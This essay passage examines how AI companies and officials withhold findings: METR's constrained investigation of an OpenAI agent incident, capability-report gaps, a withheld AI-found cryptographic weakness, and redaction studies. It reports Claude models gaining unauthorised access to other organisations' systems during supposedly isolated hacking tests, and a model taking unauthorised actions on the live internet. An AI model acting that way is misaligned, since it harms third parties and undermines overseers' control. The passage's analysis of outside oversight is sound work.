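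METR attributed these cuts to intellectual property. That is plausible, since a competitor might learn about OpenAI's training methods from the model's raw reasoning, but readers cannot test it. METR described what was missing where the two sides could agree on wording. It also opened with the same kind of assurance as in the Frontier Risk Report.

OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrets, and METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry had influenced how it drafted the report and negotiated redactions. It stood by its substantive conclusions.

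The original plan was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, after their drafts described how incomplete their evidence was.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, about 285 by the end | Too little information for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285, with answers about how OpenAI had selected them | The transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity |
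| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The evidence covered slightly more than 90% of activity on the agents' main message board |

After the first visit, METR asked for a broader set of records but offered to go ahead without it if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because assembling the records would take time. When METR's second draft warned that it might be missing important events, OpenAI repeated METR's calculation, found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and collected a much more complete set. OpenAI may have wanted a thorough investigation anyway, but the sequence suggests that an evaluator has some leverage if it can tell readers how little it has seen.

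Before publication on 26 August, OpenAI reviewed several drafts and sent redactions on three of them. That same day it published its own account of the incident, which METR had not seen in advance.

Online critics called the investigation far too narrow, and some said it should not be called independent. Most of their factual complaints were correct, including those about the seven questions, the missing model and the use of Sol. One critic wrongly said that OpenAI had restricted the investigators to 7–13 July. The agreed period began on 26 June, although almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The mistake is understandable, because Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a summary by one of the investigators, also gave 7–13 July as the period OpenAI had defined.

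Another critic said that OpenAI could redact whatever it did not like. METR said that OpenAI could redact only non-public information, not METR's opinions. But almost everything the investigators learned at OpenAI's offices was non-public, so METR could have published a harsh opinion, but OpenAI could have removed much of the evidence for it.

### The agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic also had four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its own assessment and announced that METR would investigate independently.

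The announced terms are more generous than OpenAI's. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should let it examine whether the incidents were part of a pattern. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary.

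All of those terms concern what METR may see. Allowing employees to share confidential information with METR does not give METR permission to publish it, and Anthropic did not say in its announcement of the terms who would decide what METR could publish.

| | Frontier Risk Report | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Six days on site over three visits | Eight weeks, extendable by agreement |
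| Scope | Risk of rogue deployments at four companies | Seven questions about 26 June to 13 July | Four incidents, with transcripts from outside the incident period |
| Models | Each company's most capable internal models | No access to the main model | "Wide-ranging access", without details of models |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Not announced |
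| Withdrawal | Silent exit before approving disclosures | Not described | Not announced |

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found three incidents. Preparing for an outside review had already led the company to a fourth, which it found in August in transcripts that the search had missed, while gathering material for METR.

Anthropic had also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had behaved recklessly. It said that it should not have made such strong claims in July. Anthropic corrected itself, so the episode does not prove that it needed METR to do so, but it does show why a company's first account of its own incident should be checked.

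If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in November. METR's homepage did not feature a report on the incidents in early December, but the homepage shows only a selection of METR's work, and Anthropic may have granted an extension.

### What government evaluators advise

Contracts settle what an evaluator may publish, but the AAIMES Network of government AI institutes has tried to say what an evaluator should publish. It starts from a presumption of openness and wants every evaluator to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflict of interest. It says the amount of further detail should depend on how risky the system is.

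It then makes exceptions for certain kinds of material.

| Material | Who might see it in full |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks | Vetted recipients who need them for a legitimate purpose |
| Records of successful jailbreaks | The developer, and trusted bodies such as government AI institutes |
| Test questions that later models might train on | The evaluator, which should keep back a large share of them |

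Evaluators still disagree about how large the last share should be. The network also wants them to consider what a reader could infer from the details they release. For instance, a precise description of a model's refusals might reveal which trick got past them, even if the evaluator has deleted the prompt.

The network gives three reasons for withholding something: it could enable misuse, compromise safety, or spoil the test. Commercial secrecy is not one of them, so under its guidance a passage that would help a competitor but not an attacker belongs in the public version. The guidance therefore does not support OpenAI's cuts for intellectual property, which rest on its contract with METR. But the guidance is only advice, and it does not cover what an evaluator should do if a company offers access on stricter terms.

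The advice to identify the exact model matters to customers, as GAO's anonymised chatbot results showed. In one case, readers could match a finding from the UK's AI Security Institute to a model. On 4 August 2026, the institute reported that a model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* names that model as Claude Mythos 5.

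### What companies leave out of their own reports

Most of what the public knows about dangerous capabilities comes from the companies' own model reports, also called system cards. The company alone decides what to include in these and has no outside evaluator to restrain, so its omissions show what it prefers to withhold.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the sections on tests of chemical and biological knowledge with STREAM, a checklist of what outside experts need to know to judge such tests.

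At least one of the three companies partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and eight of those were fully met somewhere. No company met the other seven. Reed and colleagues drew attention to three of these:

- None of the companies printed an example question from its tests.
- None fully described its elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing power that testers used to get the best performance out of the model.
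- None specified what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion about the model's abilities.

Individual tests met fewer criteria than the combined total suggests. Google's highest-scoring test met or partly met five of the 19 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 20 for OpenAI's and 11 of 23 for Anthropic's.

Safety concerns could explain some of these gaps, since a full account of elicitation might help an attacker as much as the test questions would. But OpenAI had published a partly redacted example question in earlier work, so a company can hide the sensitive part and still show readers what kind of test it ran. Anthropic gave no example from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, so readers could not tell whether the questions required simple recall or difficult planning.

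Danger is a much weaker explanation for the third gap. If a company says which results would have worried it, attackers learn very little, but critics can hold the company to that standard. Companies might reply that they weigh many kinds of evidence together and cannot reduce the decision to a threshold. Reed and colleagues accepted that and suggested that companies instead publish indicative results, which they could revise later.

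Some of the omitted facts were already public. Google compared Gemini's scores with those of its earlier models but not with those of human experts, so its readers did not learn that Gemini rivalled specialists. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published studies and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and might have matched them on the rest. One comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

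In another case, OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later asked the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, but a reader without specialist knowledge could not have known how much the format mattered.

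All three of the study's authors had helped to write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard, and they acknowledged that reasonable people might score the reports differently. They tried to reduce this problem by discussing each score together and inviting the companies to object. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, and they thought reporting had been improving, so their figures are a poor guide to what companies publish in late 2026. The figures do show that companies left out harmless as well as dangerous information.

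### Whether restricted access is better than none

Companies let METR in voluntarily, and defenders of its terms think stricter ones would have kept it out. In the OpenAI investigation, three outsiders read the agents' messages and published their findings about six weeks after the attack, with a list of what they had not been able to examine. Without the investigation, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account and whatever Hugging Face could reconstruct from its own side. METR called the investigation an excellent precedent. Its July proposal had argued that a narrow first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner than a full one.

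Access can be useful even when evaluators publish little of what they see. The Anthropic case suggests that a company may search its records more carefully when it expects a visit from an outside evaluator. METR has also read unredacted drafts of Anthropic's risk assessments and commented on the redactions, as in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It could not have done this without the company's trust.

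Critics reply that the company gets credit for an independent investigation while controlling its scope and evidence. Readers who see the word "independent" may trust the result more than the terms justify, and few will read the footnotes where METR explained them. A narrow investigation can then leave the public more confident than the company's word alone would have, even though nobody outside the company has examined the most important questions. The next company can also cite the voluntary terms as a reason to offer no more.

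Restricted access is easier to defend when the evaluator can publish its contract terms and its doubts. METR could publish both at OpenAI, and it appears to have received more evidence because of its doubts. Letting companies leave the Frontier Risk Report silently is harder to justify, because they take their non-public evidence with them and readers never find out that METR's sample has changed.

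Some critics say restricted access and no access are not the only options, because legislators could require companies to admit evaluators. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* points to nuclear power, where the United States created an independent regulator with the authority to inspect working plants and see proprietary information. With similar authority, an AI evaluator would not have to please the company to get access.

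Giving AI evaluators legal powers of access would not settle what they could publish. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had those powers over nuclear plants, and it still spent months negotiating what the public could read about their fuel pools. A law on AI evaluators would need separate rules to give them access and to protect their right to report what they found.

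## How a warning without details affects those who must act

When officials warn people about a finding but withhold its details, those people have to act on very little information. On 2 December 2026, the US government urged a much faster replacement of widely used cryptography because AI companies had discovered weaknesses in it, but officials did not name the weak part. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a different cryptographic discovery in full, so readers could compare an open finding with a withheld one.

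Both discoveries concern public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key and check each other's identity. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. Most websites use RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or elliptic curves such as P-256 and P-384 (the larger number means a stronger curve). A big enough quantum computer could break both, though no publicly known machine comes close. Post-quantum cryptography is the planned replacement. Its main American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

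### From rumour to confirmation

On 16 November, Anthropic shared draft results about lattices with several cryptographers who belong to a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The US government also received drafts.

Rumours spread before anything was public. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the AI companies were withholding cryptographic "bombshells", according to a timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Some people speculated that a company had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told customers on 28 November it had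 seen no specific, actionable sign of an immediate practical threat.

The next day an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to CIRG's website. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), and Weis had to explain that he was not announcing anything. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's work, posted a scrambled version of the title of its main paper, and somebody had unscrambled it by 7:10 the following morning.

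Anthropic released four papers at about 6 p.m. on 30 November. The most important one describes a way for a quantum computer to solve some lattice problems faster than any known method, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's security, though it lowered the company's long-term confidence in the type of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG published its own assessment that evening and agreed that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard.

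In its warning, published around midday on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, and said that recent discoveries by AI companies contributed to a "significant threat". In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". An American official told The Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a discovery other than those in Anthropic's papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

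Late that evening a group of technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to switch "as soon as possible". Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, added: "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." He said his company had been briefed but could not yet give all the details, according to *‘Do not ignore this’* in The Straits Times. On 3 December British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in current use and said they saw "no immediate threat", according to a Register article quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

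On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had told the government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

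### The published finding and the withheld one

The six parts of the invented water report are a convenient way to compare the two disclosures.

| Part | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | A quantum computer could solve some lattice problems faster, at very large sizes | Some cryptography now in use is weaker than experts believed |
| Severity | No practical effect on current standards | A "significant threat", but not "immediate and widespread" |
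| Systems affected | The problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, at sizes nobody uses | Not named |
| Method | Published | Withheld |
| Evidence | Published proofs | Withheld |
| Existence | Public two weeks after outsiders received drafts | Public after an undisclosed delay |

Publishing the method let outsiders check how severe the lattice result was. CIRG gave the attack's running time as roughly n^(O(log n)), where n is the size of each component of the lattice and the number of components is fixed. That grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected for such an attack. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and are strengthened by adding components, which greatly increases the computation the attack needs. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the weakest versions. Anthropic also published versions of its main claims for the proof checker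 Lean, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, so other researchers could check the logic by computer.

Within a day this produced practical advice. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told researchers to study the new line of attack and told organisations already using the standards to do nothing, arguing that a mistake made while hurriedly changing keys was the greater risk. He said everyone else could ignore the news. Nobody outside the group briefed on the withheld findings could give such confident advice about them, because "do nothing" and "hurry" are both dangerous if wrong.

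The open finding still caused some alarm. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left "random folks like me" to reassure cryptocurrency owners, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Two weeks of private review usefully gave the cryptographers time to estimate the cost of the attack. But several people knew that a paper existed and could not describe it, and the public imagined something much worse. Anthropic could have reduced that problem by publishing one sentence before the weekend saying that the forthcoming result did not threaten any system in use.

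### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

CIRG was set up to review advances in code-breaking and to advise on how to disclose a break, communicate with the people affected and prepare replacements. Its 21 members work at universities and companies in North America, Europe and Asia but serve in a personal capacity. They include Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins.

The group could be very useful to a company that has found a weakness and doesn't know whom to tell. But Otto noted when CIRG launched that it had not explained how it would choose incidents or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. The biosecurity board that reviewed the bird flu papers at least had a government mandate and published its votes. CIRG depends on companies to show it their results, and its published assessment covers only the lattice papers.

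Some CIRG members have financial ties to cryptocurrencies, whose prices can move in response to the group's judgements. According to The Block, Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan is also chief scientific officer at Algorand, a cryptocurrency organisation. CIRG's membership list gives only his university. Anyone can check the lattice assessment against the papers, so this does not cast doubt on it. Such ties would matter much more if the group reviewed a finding that readers could not see.

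CIRG also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each. Peikert had made a similar request on 20 November, arguing that uncertainty about AI's abilities "muddies decisions about which schemes to trust", as quoted in Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. If a company reported that a powerful model had failed for months to weaken P-384, for example, a bank would know that P-384 was a reasonable temporary choice. But a complete list of the systems that survived would also identify the ones that did not.

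### Who had a briefing, and who had to guess

The American government and the two AI companies knew the details. Cloudflare knew at least some of them, and British officials evidently had information that the NSA had not published. What the other companies knew is less clear, because signing the joint appeal does not prove that a company was briefed. Some versions of the appeal listed SpaceX, but Elon Musk said he had been busy and "missed the request" to include it.

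Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said nobody had told it what the discoveries were. Its engineers assumed that at least one widely used system might now be within reach of "well-resourced state actors", and that the threat was therefore "immediate but narrow". They decided to make Firefox prefer P-384 to P-256 when a website does not support post-quantum encryption. Mozilla had to make this decision, which millions of people depend on, from public statements.

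Other experts studied the wording of the NSA's advisory. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA had told operators to look for curves other than P-384 and P-521 but accepted RSA as a temporary measure.

The NSA might have written the same list of curves without any new discovery, since CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that the agency had already dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015. A footnote in the advisory is stronger evidence of a discovery. The NSA allowed 2048-bit RSA in some older systems but made no such allowance for P-256, although cryptographers normally consider P-256 harder to break.

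Prince, who had been briefed, gave broader advice. When asked what was vulnerable, he said to assume "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". He may have been thinking of the long term, since quantum computers threaten both. But a reader trying to decide whether RSA would be adequate for another year got different answers from Prince and the NSA.

Google acted as though P-256 was the main concern. By 4 December it had announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would show a full-page warning on websites whose certificates depend on a certificate authority using P-256. (A certificate is a file that proves a website's identity, and a certificate authority is the organisation that signs it.) Mozilla said it was also moving away from P-256 but set no date. Google did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, so the difference might reflect a briefing or a different judgement.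 Kobeissi cautioned that neither announcement showed the companies believed there was "a practical break of P-256 today".

### What five readers could do

A bank could start work immediately. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the NSA told operators to list the algorithms in each system, modernise how they issue certificates and identify equipment they cannot patch. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that they should isolate and monitor anything they cannot fix at once. The agency wrote this for national security systems, but most of it applies equally well to a bank. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, which is a good reason to begin with data that must stay secret for many years.

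The bank must decide what to do next. Suppose breaking one key costs an attacker $20 million (the figures here are invented). Nobody would spend that to read one customer's session, but a hostile state might spend it to break the key that signs the bank's software updates, so the bank should replace its signing keys first. If breaking a key costs $2,000, ordinary connections to wealthy customers and business partners are in danger too, and the bank might need to switch off some services until it has repaired them. Valsorda and Mozilla both thought an expensive attack more likely, but they were interpreting the phrase "immediate and widespread", which also fits a threat that is widespread but still some way off.

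A small software maker had much less to decide, because larger companies would do most of the work. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, calculated that about one in four unexpired certificates depended on an authority that Chrome would reject, but that nearly all of those certificates would expire before the deadline. The certificate authority or hosting provider would replace them, usually without the website's owner noticing. CNA reported that just over half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key of their own, but Chrome was not going to test those keys. A small company that confused the two figures could waste a lot of effort replacing certificates that still worked.

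The best advice for such a company was Valsorda's, to "make sure you can update things". The exception is a firm whose devices use a permanent key to check updates. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* noted that these mechanisms can be difficult or impossible to replace once customers have the equipment. A firm about to ship 50,000 such door locks that use a 256-bit curve has to choose between an expensive delay and the risk of selling a product it can never repair. It would know which to choose if it knew which algorithms were affected.

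Britain could combine the public warning with what its officials already knew. Richard Horne, the head of its National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations with sensitive data to speed up but keep a measured approach. A foreign government without that information had to decide how far to trust the NSA, which protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones. The security expert Bruce Schneier was surprised by the agency's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new (Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

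A government that distrusted ML-KEM could use a "hybrid", which combines the new method with an older one so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA had previously discouraged hybrids but now permitted a common one that pairs ML-KEM with a 256-bit curve called X25519. Valsorda thought this showed how urgently the agency wanted people to move. But if he was right about 256-bit curves, X25519 gives less protection than it used to. The government would do better to pair ML-KEM with P-384, though without the details it could not be sure that P-384 was secure either.

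The academic cryptographer could look for mistakes in the lattice papers' proofs, try to improve the attack or work out which designs avoided it. Because the other findings were withheld, she could do almost nothing with the warning and could not even tell whether her own research relied on a weakened assumption. She could try to rediscover the weakness, as many of her colleagues presumably did. If she succeeded, she would have no public rule for deciding whether to publish, although advising people in that position is part of CIRG's purpose.

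Bitcoin investors had reason to pay attention because Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to authorise payments. Kobeissi had said on 30 November that the lattice result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum as they then operated. He was right about the lattice result, but anyone who took this as general reassurance would have been unprepared for the NSA's warning two days later. *Don’t Panic!* (Lefkowitz, 2026) links to a Bloomberg report that bitcoin had fallen below $50,000 by 4 December.

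Bloomberg plausibly connected the fall with fears about encryption, but the timing does not show how much of the fall those fears caused. Traders were reacting to the NSA's warning, Prince's comments and the browser makers' plans, all within a few days. On the same day the investor Martin Shkreli falsely claimed that there was a proof that ordinary computers could efficiently do everything quantum computers can, and OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny it. Some people may have sold for reasons unrelated to cryptography. The fall also does not show that secrecy was to blame, since a full account of a weakness in elliptic curves might have pushed the price even lower.

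The investor could at least check which cryptocurrencies had a plan, with a target date, to replace their signatures. The Block reported, for instance, that the Ethereum Foundation had already brought forward its target for resisting quantum and AI attacks to mid-2028.

### The argument over the missing details

The best defence of the warning is that most organisations could follow it without knowing what was wrong. The post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics, so moving to them helps whether the weakness is in P-256, a larger group of curves or something else. The NSA named the replacements and suggested temporary measures for systems that could not move yet.

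Publishing the details could also do lasting damage. When Anthropic published an attack on an experimental signature scheme called HAWK in July, HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, and no production system had to change. Elliptic curves cannot be removed from the internet that quickly. Even after everyone has switched, an attacker could use a published method to read encrypted traffic they had already recorded. No later fix can protect that traffic, which is an argument for keeping the method secret even after the migration is complete.

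Secrecy may not last that long, however. In the exposure model, a warning is meant to speed up repairs without giving attackers the method, but it can also speed up rediscovery by revealing that there is something to find. OpenAI and Anthropic found their weaknesses separately and acknowledged that American laboratories were not the only ones doing such research. They did not say whether they had found the same weakness, so their separate discoveries are only modest evidence that a third group would find it soon. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Encryption Scare* argued that malicious hackers would eventually get comparable models through leaks or public releases.

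Keeping the method secret is therefore much easier to defend than keeping secret which algorithms were weak. Valsorda published his conclusion about 256-bit curves within hours of the advisory, and a skilled attacker could have made the same inference. Small firms and public bodies with no cryptographer on staff were the least able to make it. If Valsorda was right, withholding the name protected very little by 3 December and left those readers without the fact they most needed. If he was wrong, some organisations were spending money on the wrong repairs because officials had neither confirmed nor corrected his reading.

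The lack of an outside check is a more serious problem for the claims about severity. The government reached its view "in consultation with these technology companies". Those companies benefit from looking capable and responsible, and officials have reason to avoid a panic. These motives don't mean the assessment was wrong, and Britain's agreement gives it some support. But the British statement contained no evidence that an outsider could test, and the companies' joint statement did not include a cryptographic proof that could confirm the result without revealing it.

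Briefed companies also gained time. Cloudflare could plan its repairs knowing something about the threat, while Mozilla had to plan for several possibilities. Briefing Cloudflare also helped the public, because it carries a large share of internet traffic. Briefing every company would have made a leak almost certain. There is no public evidence that anyone traded on a briefing. But the government has not published which organisations it briefed or how it chose them, so a competitor has no way to object.

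The companies' own timetable may have been the most useful clue for everyone else. An executive order had already brought the federal deadline for the transition forward from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI and Anthropic, which knew what was wrong, planned to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 and their critical systems sooner. A bank working towards 2030 could reasonably conclude that it was going too slowly. Telling the bank so directly on 2 December would have been better than leaving it to work this out from a press statement three days later.

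### What makes a warning usable

People can act on a warning that leaves out the full finding if the warning tells them what to do, which systems it covers, how quickly to act and when they will learn more.

| Element | What readers had by 5 December | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Move to post-quantum cryptography, with RSA or P-384 as a temporary measure | An order of priority for those who cannot do everything at once |
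| Scope | "Some" of the cryptography now in use, but not the post-quantum standards | The names of the affected algorithms |
| Urgency | "Immediately" for national security systems, but no immediate threat to the public | Separate deadlines for banks, hospitals and other users |
| Date for more detail | None | A date or a condition for publication |

Officials could have supplied most of this without describing an attack. They might have written that organisations should stop using 256-bit curves for long-lived signing keys by March and for everything else by the end of 2027, that P-384 was acceptable until then, and that home users needed only to install updates. This invented example assumes that Valsorda guessed correctly. Such advice would give attackers a hint about where to look, but Google's deadline for P-256 gave them much the same hint.

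Setting separate deadlines is also safer than publishing the cost of an attack. A hostile state would know from an exact cost whether the attack was worth attempting. A deadline lets a bank know how soon to act while revealing much less about the reason.

A date for the next update would have been the easiest missing detail to supply. The government and the companies could have promised an update in June 2027, even if it said only that the method had to stay secret for another six months. The grid report was withheld for five years partly because nobody had a deadline for explaining the delay. With a date, a bank could decide whether to make an expensive choice now or wait for better information, and a legislator would know when to start asking questions.

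## How withheld findings affect public trust

Readers draw conclusions from what an expert body leaves out. Valsorda did so within hours of the NSA's cryptography warning, as did critics of METR's investigation when they saw how much OpenAI could cut. Attackers can also use such conclusions if they are correct, and wrong ones can damage trust in a body that had a good reason to keep quiet.

### What readers can infer from a gap

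Suppose that over several years the water regulator's engineers deliver 1,000 findings, and 10% of them are serious, meaning that an attacker could use them to hurt people. The regulator withholds 90% of the serious findings. It also withholds 20% of the harmless ones, because its officials are cautious and sometimes misjudge a passage. (All these figures are invented.)

The regulator therefore withholds 90 serious findings and 180 harmless ones. A reader who notices a gap can work out the chance that the missing finding is serious:

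(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

Before noticing the gap, the reader would have put the chance at 10%. Of the 730 findings the regulator publishes, only 10 (about 1.4%) are serious.

An attacker who investigated the withheld subjects at random would need about three attempts on average to find a serious flaw, instead of ten. The regulator has kept the details secret but still shown the attacker where to look. A resident who treats every gap as an emergency will be wrong two times out of three.

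These odds depend heavily on how many harmless findings the regulator withholds. In each row below, it withholds 90% of the serious ones.

| Share of harmless findings withheld | Harmless findings lost, out of 900 | Chance that a withheld finding is serious |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 67% |
| 20% | 180 | 33% |
| 50% | 450 | 17% |
| 90% | 810 | 10% |

A regulator with excellent judgement withholds few harmless findings, so the gaps in its reports reveal the most. It also has a reason to withhold fewer over time, because gaps make readers suspicious and it can reduce their number by releasing harmless findings that it had kept back out of caution. But each release makes the remaining gaps look worse. If the regulator released every harmless finding, readers would know that every gap concealed a serious one.

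Outsiders rarely know how often a regulator withholds findings, so they have to guess. One resident might think it withholds 5% of harmless findings, while her neighbour thinks it withholds 50%. Seeing the same gap in a report, the first would put the chance that something serious was withheld at 67% and the second at 17%, without either making a mistake in reasoning.

A suspicious resident might also wonder whether the regulator is protecting itself. Suppose 90 of the 900 harmless findings would embarrass the regulator, and it withholds all of these and 90 other harmless ones. A third of the withheld findings are now embarrassing and another third are dangerous. But the regulator still withholds 180 harmless findings, as before, so the resident cannot distinguish it from an honest one by counting withheld findings.

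### Withholding a whole category

The regulator can prevent these inferences by withholding every finding of a certain kind, whatever it contains. A withheld finding then has a 10% chance of being serious, the same as before anyone noticed the gap, so the attacker gets no shortlist and the resident has no new reason to worry.

GAO anonymised the results of all four chatbots. If it had named three and left one blank, readers would have assumed the worst about the fourth. For the same reason, METR's staff avoid confirming even that they lack access to something. If they denied having access whenever they truthfully could, people could infer from their silence on other occasions that they had it.

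A rule that keeps a whole category of findings secret works only if the body adopts it before seeing the results and then makes no exceptions. If an official publishes one reassuring result from that category, people will be suspicious the next time the body withholds one. If the body starts withholding findings it used to publish, people will ask what has changed, as they did when the US government's AI testing centre stopped publishing reports in 2026.

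The obvious drawback is that the public loses access to many harmless findings. In the invented example, the regulator would withhold 720 more of them than it did when it judged each one separately. It would also withhold the ten serious findings that it used to publish, perhaps because it had no other way to reach the people who needed to make repairs.

A rule that withholds every finding in a category also weakens accountability, because readers cannot infer from the withholding whether a particular finding is dangerous or embarrassing. An official could use a broad category to hide a mistake and truthfully say that he had treated the finding like all the others.

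A narrow rule for withholding details would damage public trust much less. The regulator could publish the conclusion and severity of every finding but always delete the name of the equipment and the commands that the engineers used. Because every report would have these deletions, readers could infer nothing from them, but they could still see which findings were serious. The rule does not help when publishing the conclusion would itself be dangerous.

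### Black boxes over blank space

In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues tested whether redactions make people more suspicious even when the visible text is the same. They expected readers to infer that a government that redacts a document must have something to hide.

They chose the crash of TWA Flight 800, which exploded soon after leaving New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Official investigators concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in a tank. According to a popular conspiracy theory, the US Navy hit the plane with a missile by accident and the government covered it up.

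For the first study, in spring 2014, the researchers recruited 2,524 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read a short, balanced account of both explanations and were then divided at random into three groups. One group read three genuine government documents that supported the official explanation: a radio transcript, a summary of radar evidence and the conclusion of the accident report. The second group read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so that officials appeared to have removed something. The control group read recipes from a 1930s cookbook.

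Everyone then rated five statements about the crash and the investigation, such as the claim that the government was covering up the true cause. The researchers averaged each person's answers on a scale from 1 to 6, with higher scores meaning stronger belief in a conspiracy. They counted anyone above the midpoint as a believer.

The second study, in August 2015, had 2,515 new participants. This time, before reading the redacted documents, people saw a note in which the government explained that the redactions protected aviation safety and national security.

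| Share of believers | Redacted documents | Clean documents | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no reason given | 24% | 18% | 26% |
| Study 2, security reason given | 24% | 20% | 29% |

The clean documents persuaded some people that the official explanation was right, but adding black boxes undid much of that effect. In the first study, clean documents lowered the average score by 0.27 points compared with the recipes, and the boxes reduced that drop by 0.19 points. The remaining difference between the redacted documents and the recipes was too small to be statistically reliable. Inattention does not seem to explain the boxes' effect, because people spent almost as long on the redacted documents (285 seconds on average) as on the clean ones (287 seconds).

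With a security reason, the redaction boxes cancelled about half of the benefit, and Nyhan and colleagues found that the redacted documents still reduced belief in the conspiracy compared with the recipes. The two studies can't show whether the reason helped, because they took place 15 months apart with different people and neither compared redactions with and without a reason. The second study shows that a plausible reason is not enough to remove the suspicion.

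The researchers had expected redactions to have a greater effect on people already inclined to believe in conspiracies, but they did not find this. In the first study, redactions raised the average score by about 0.28 points among people without that inclination and 0.14 among people with it. In the second study, the increase was about 0.06 points among people without the inclination and 0.17 among people with it. The difference between the groups was not statistically reliable in either study. An agency therefore cannot assume that only habitual conspiracy theorists will object to its redactions.

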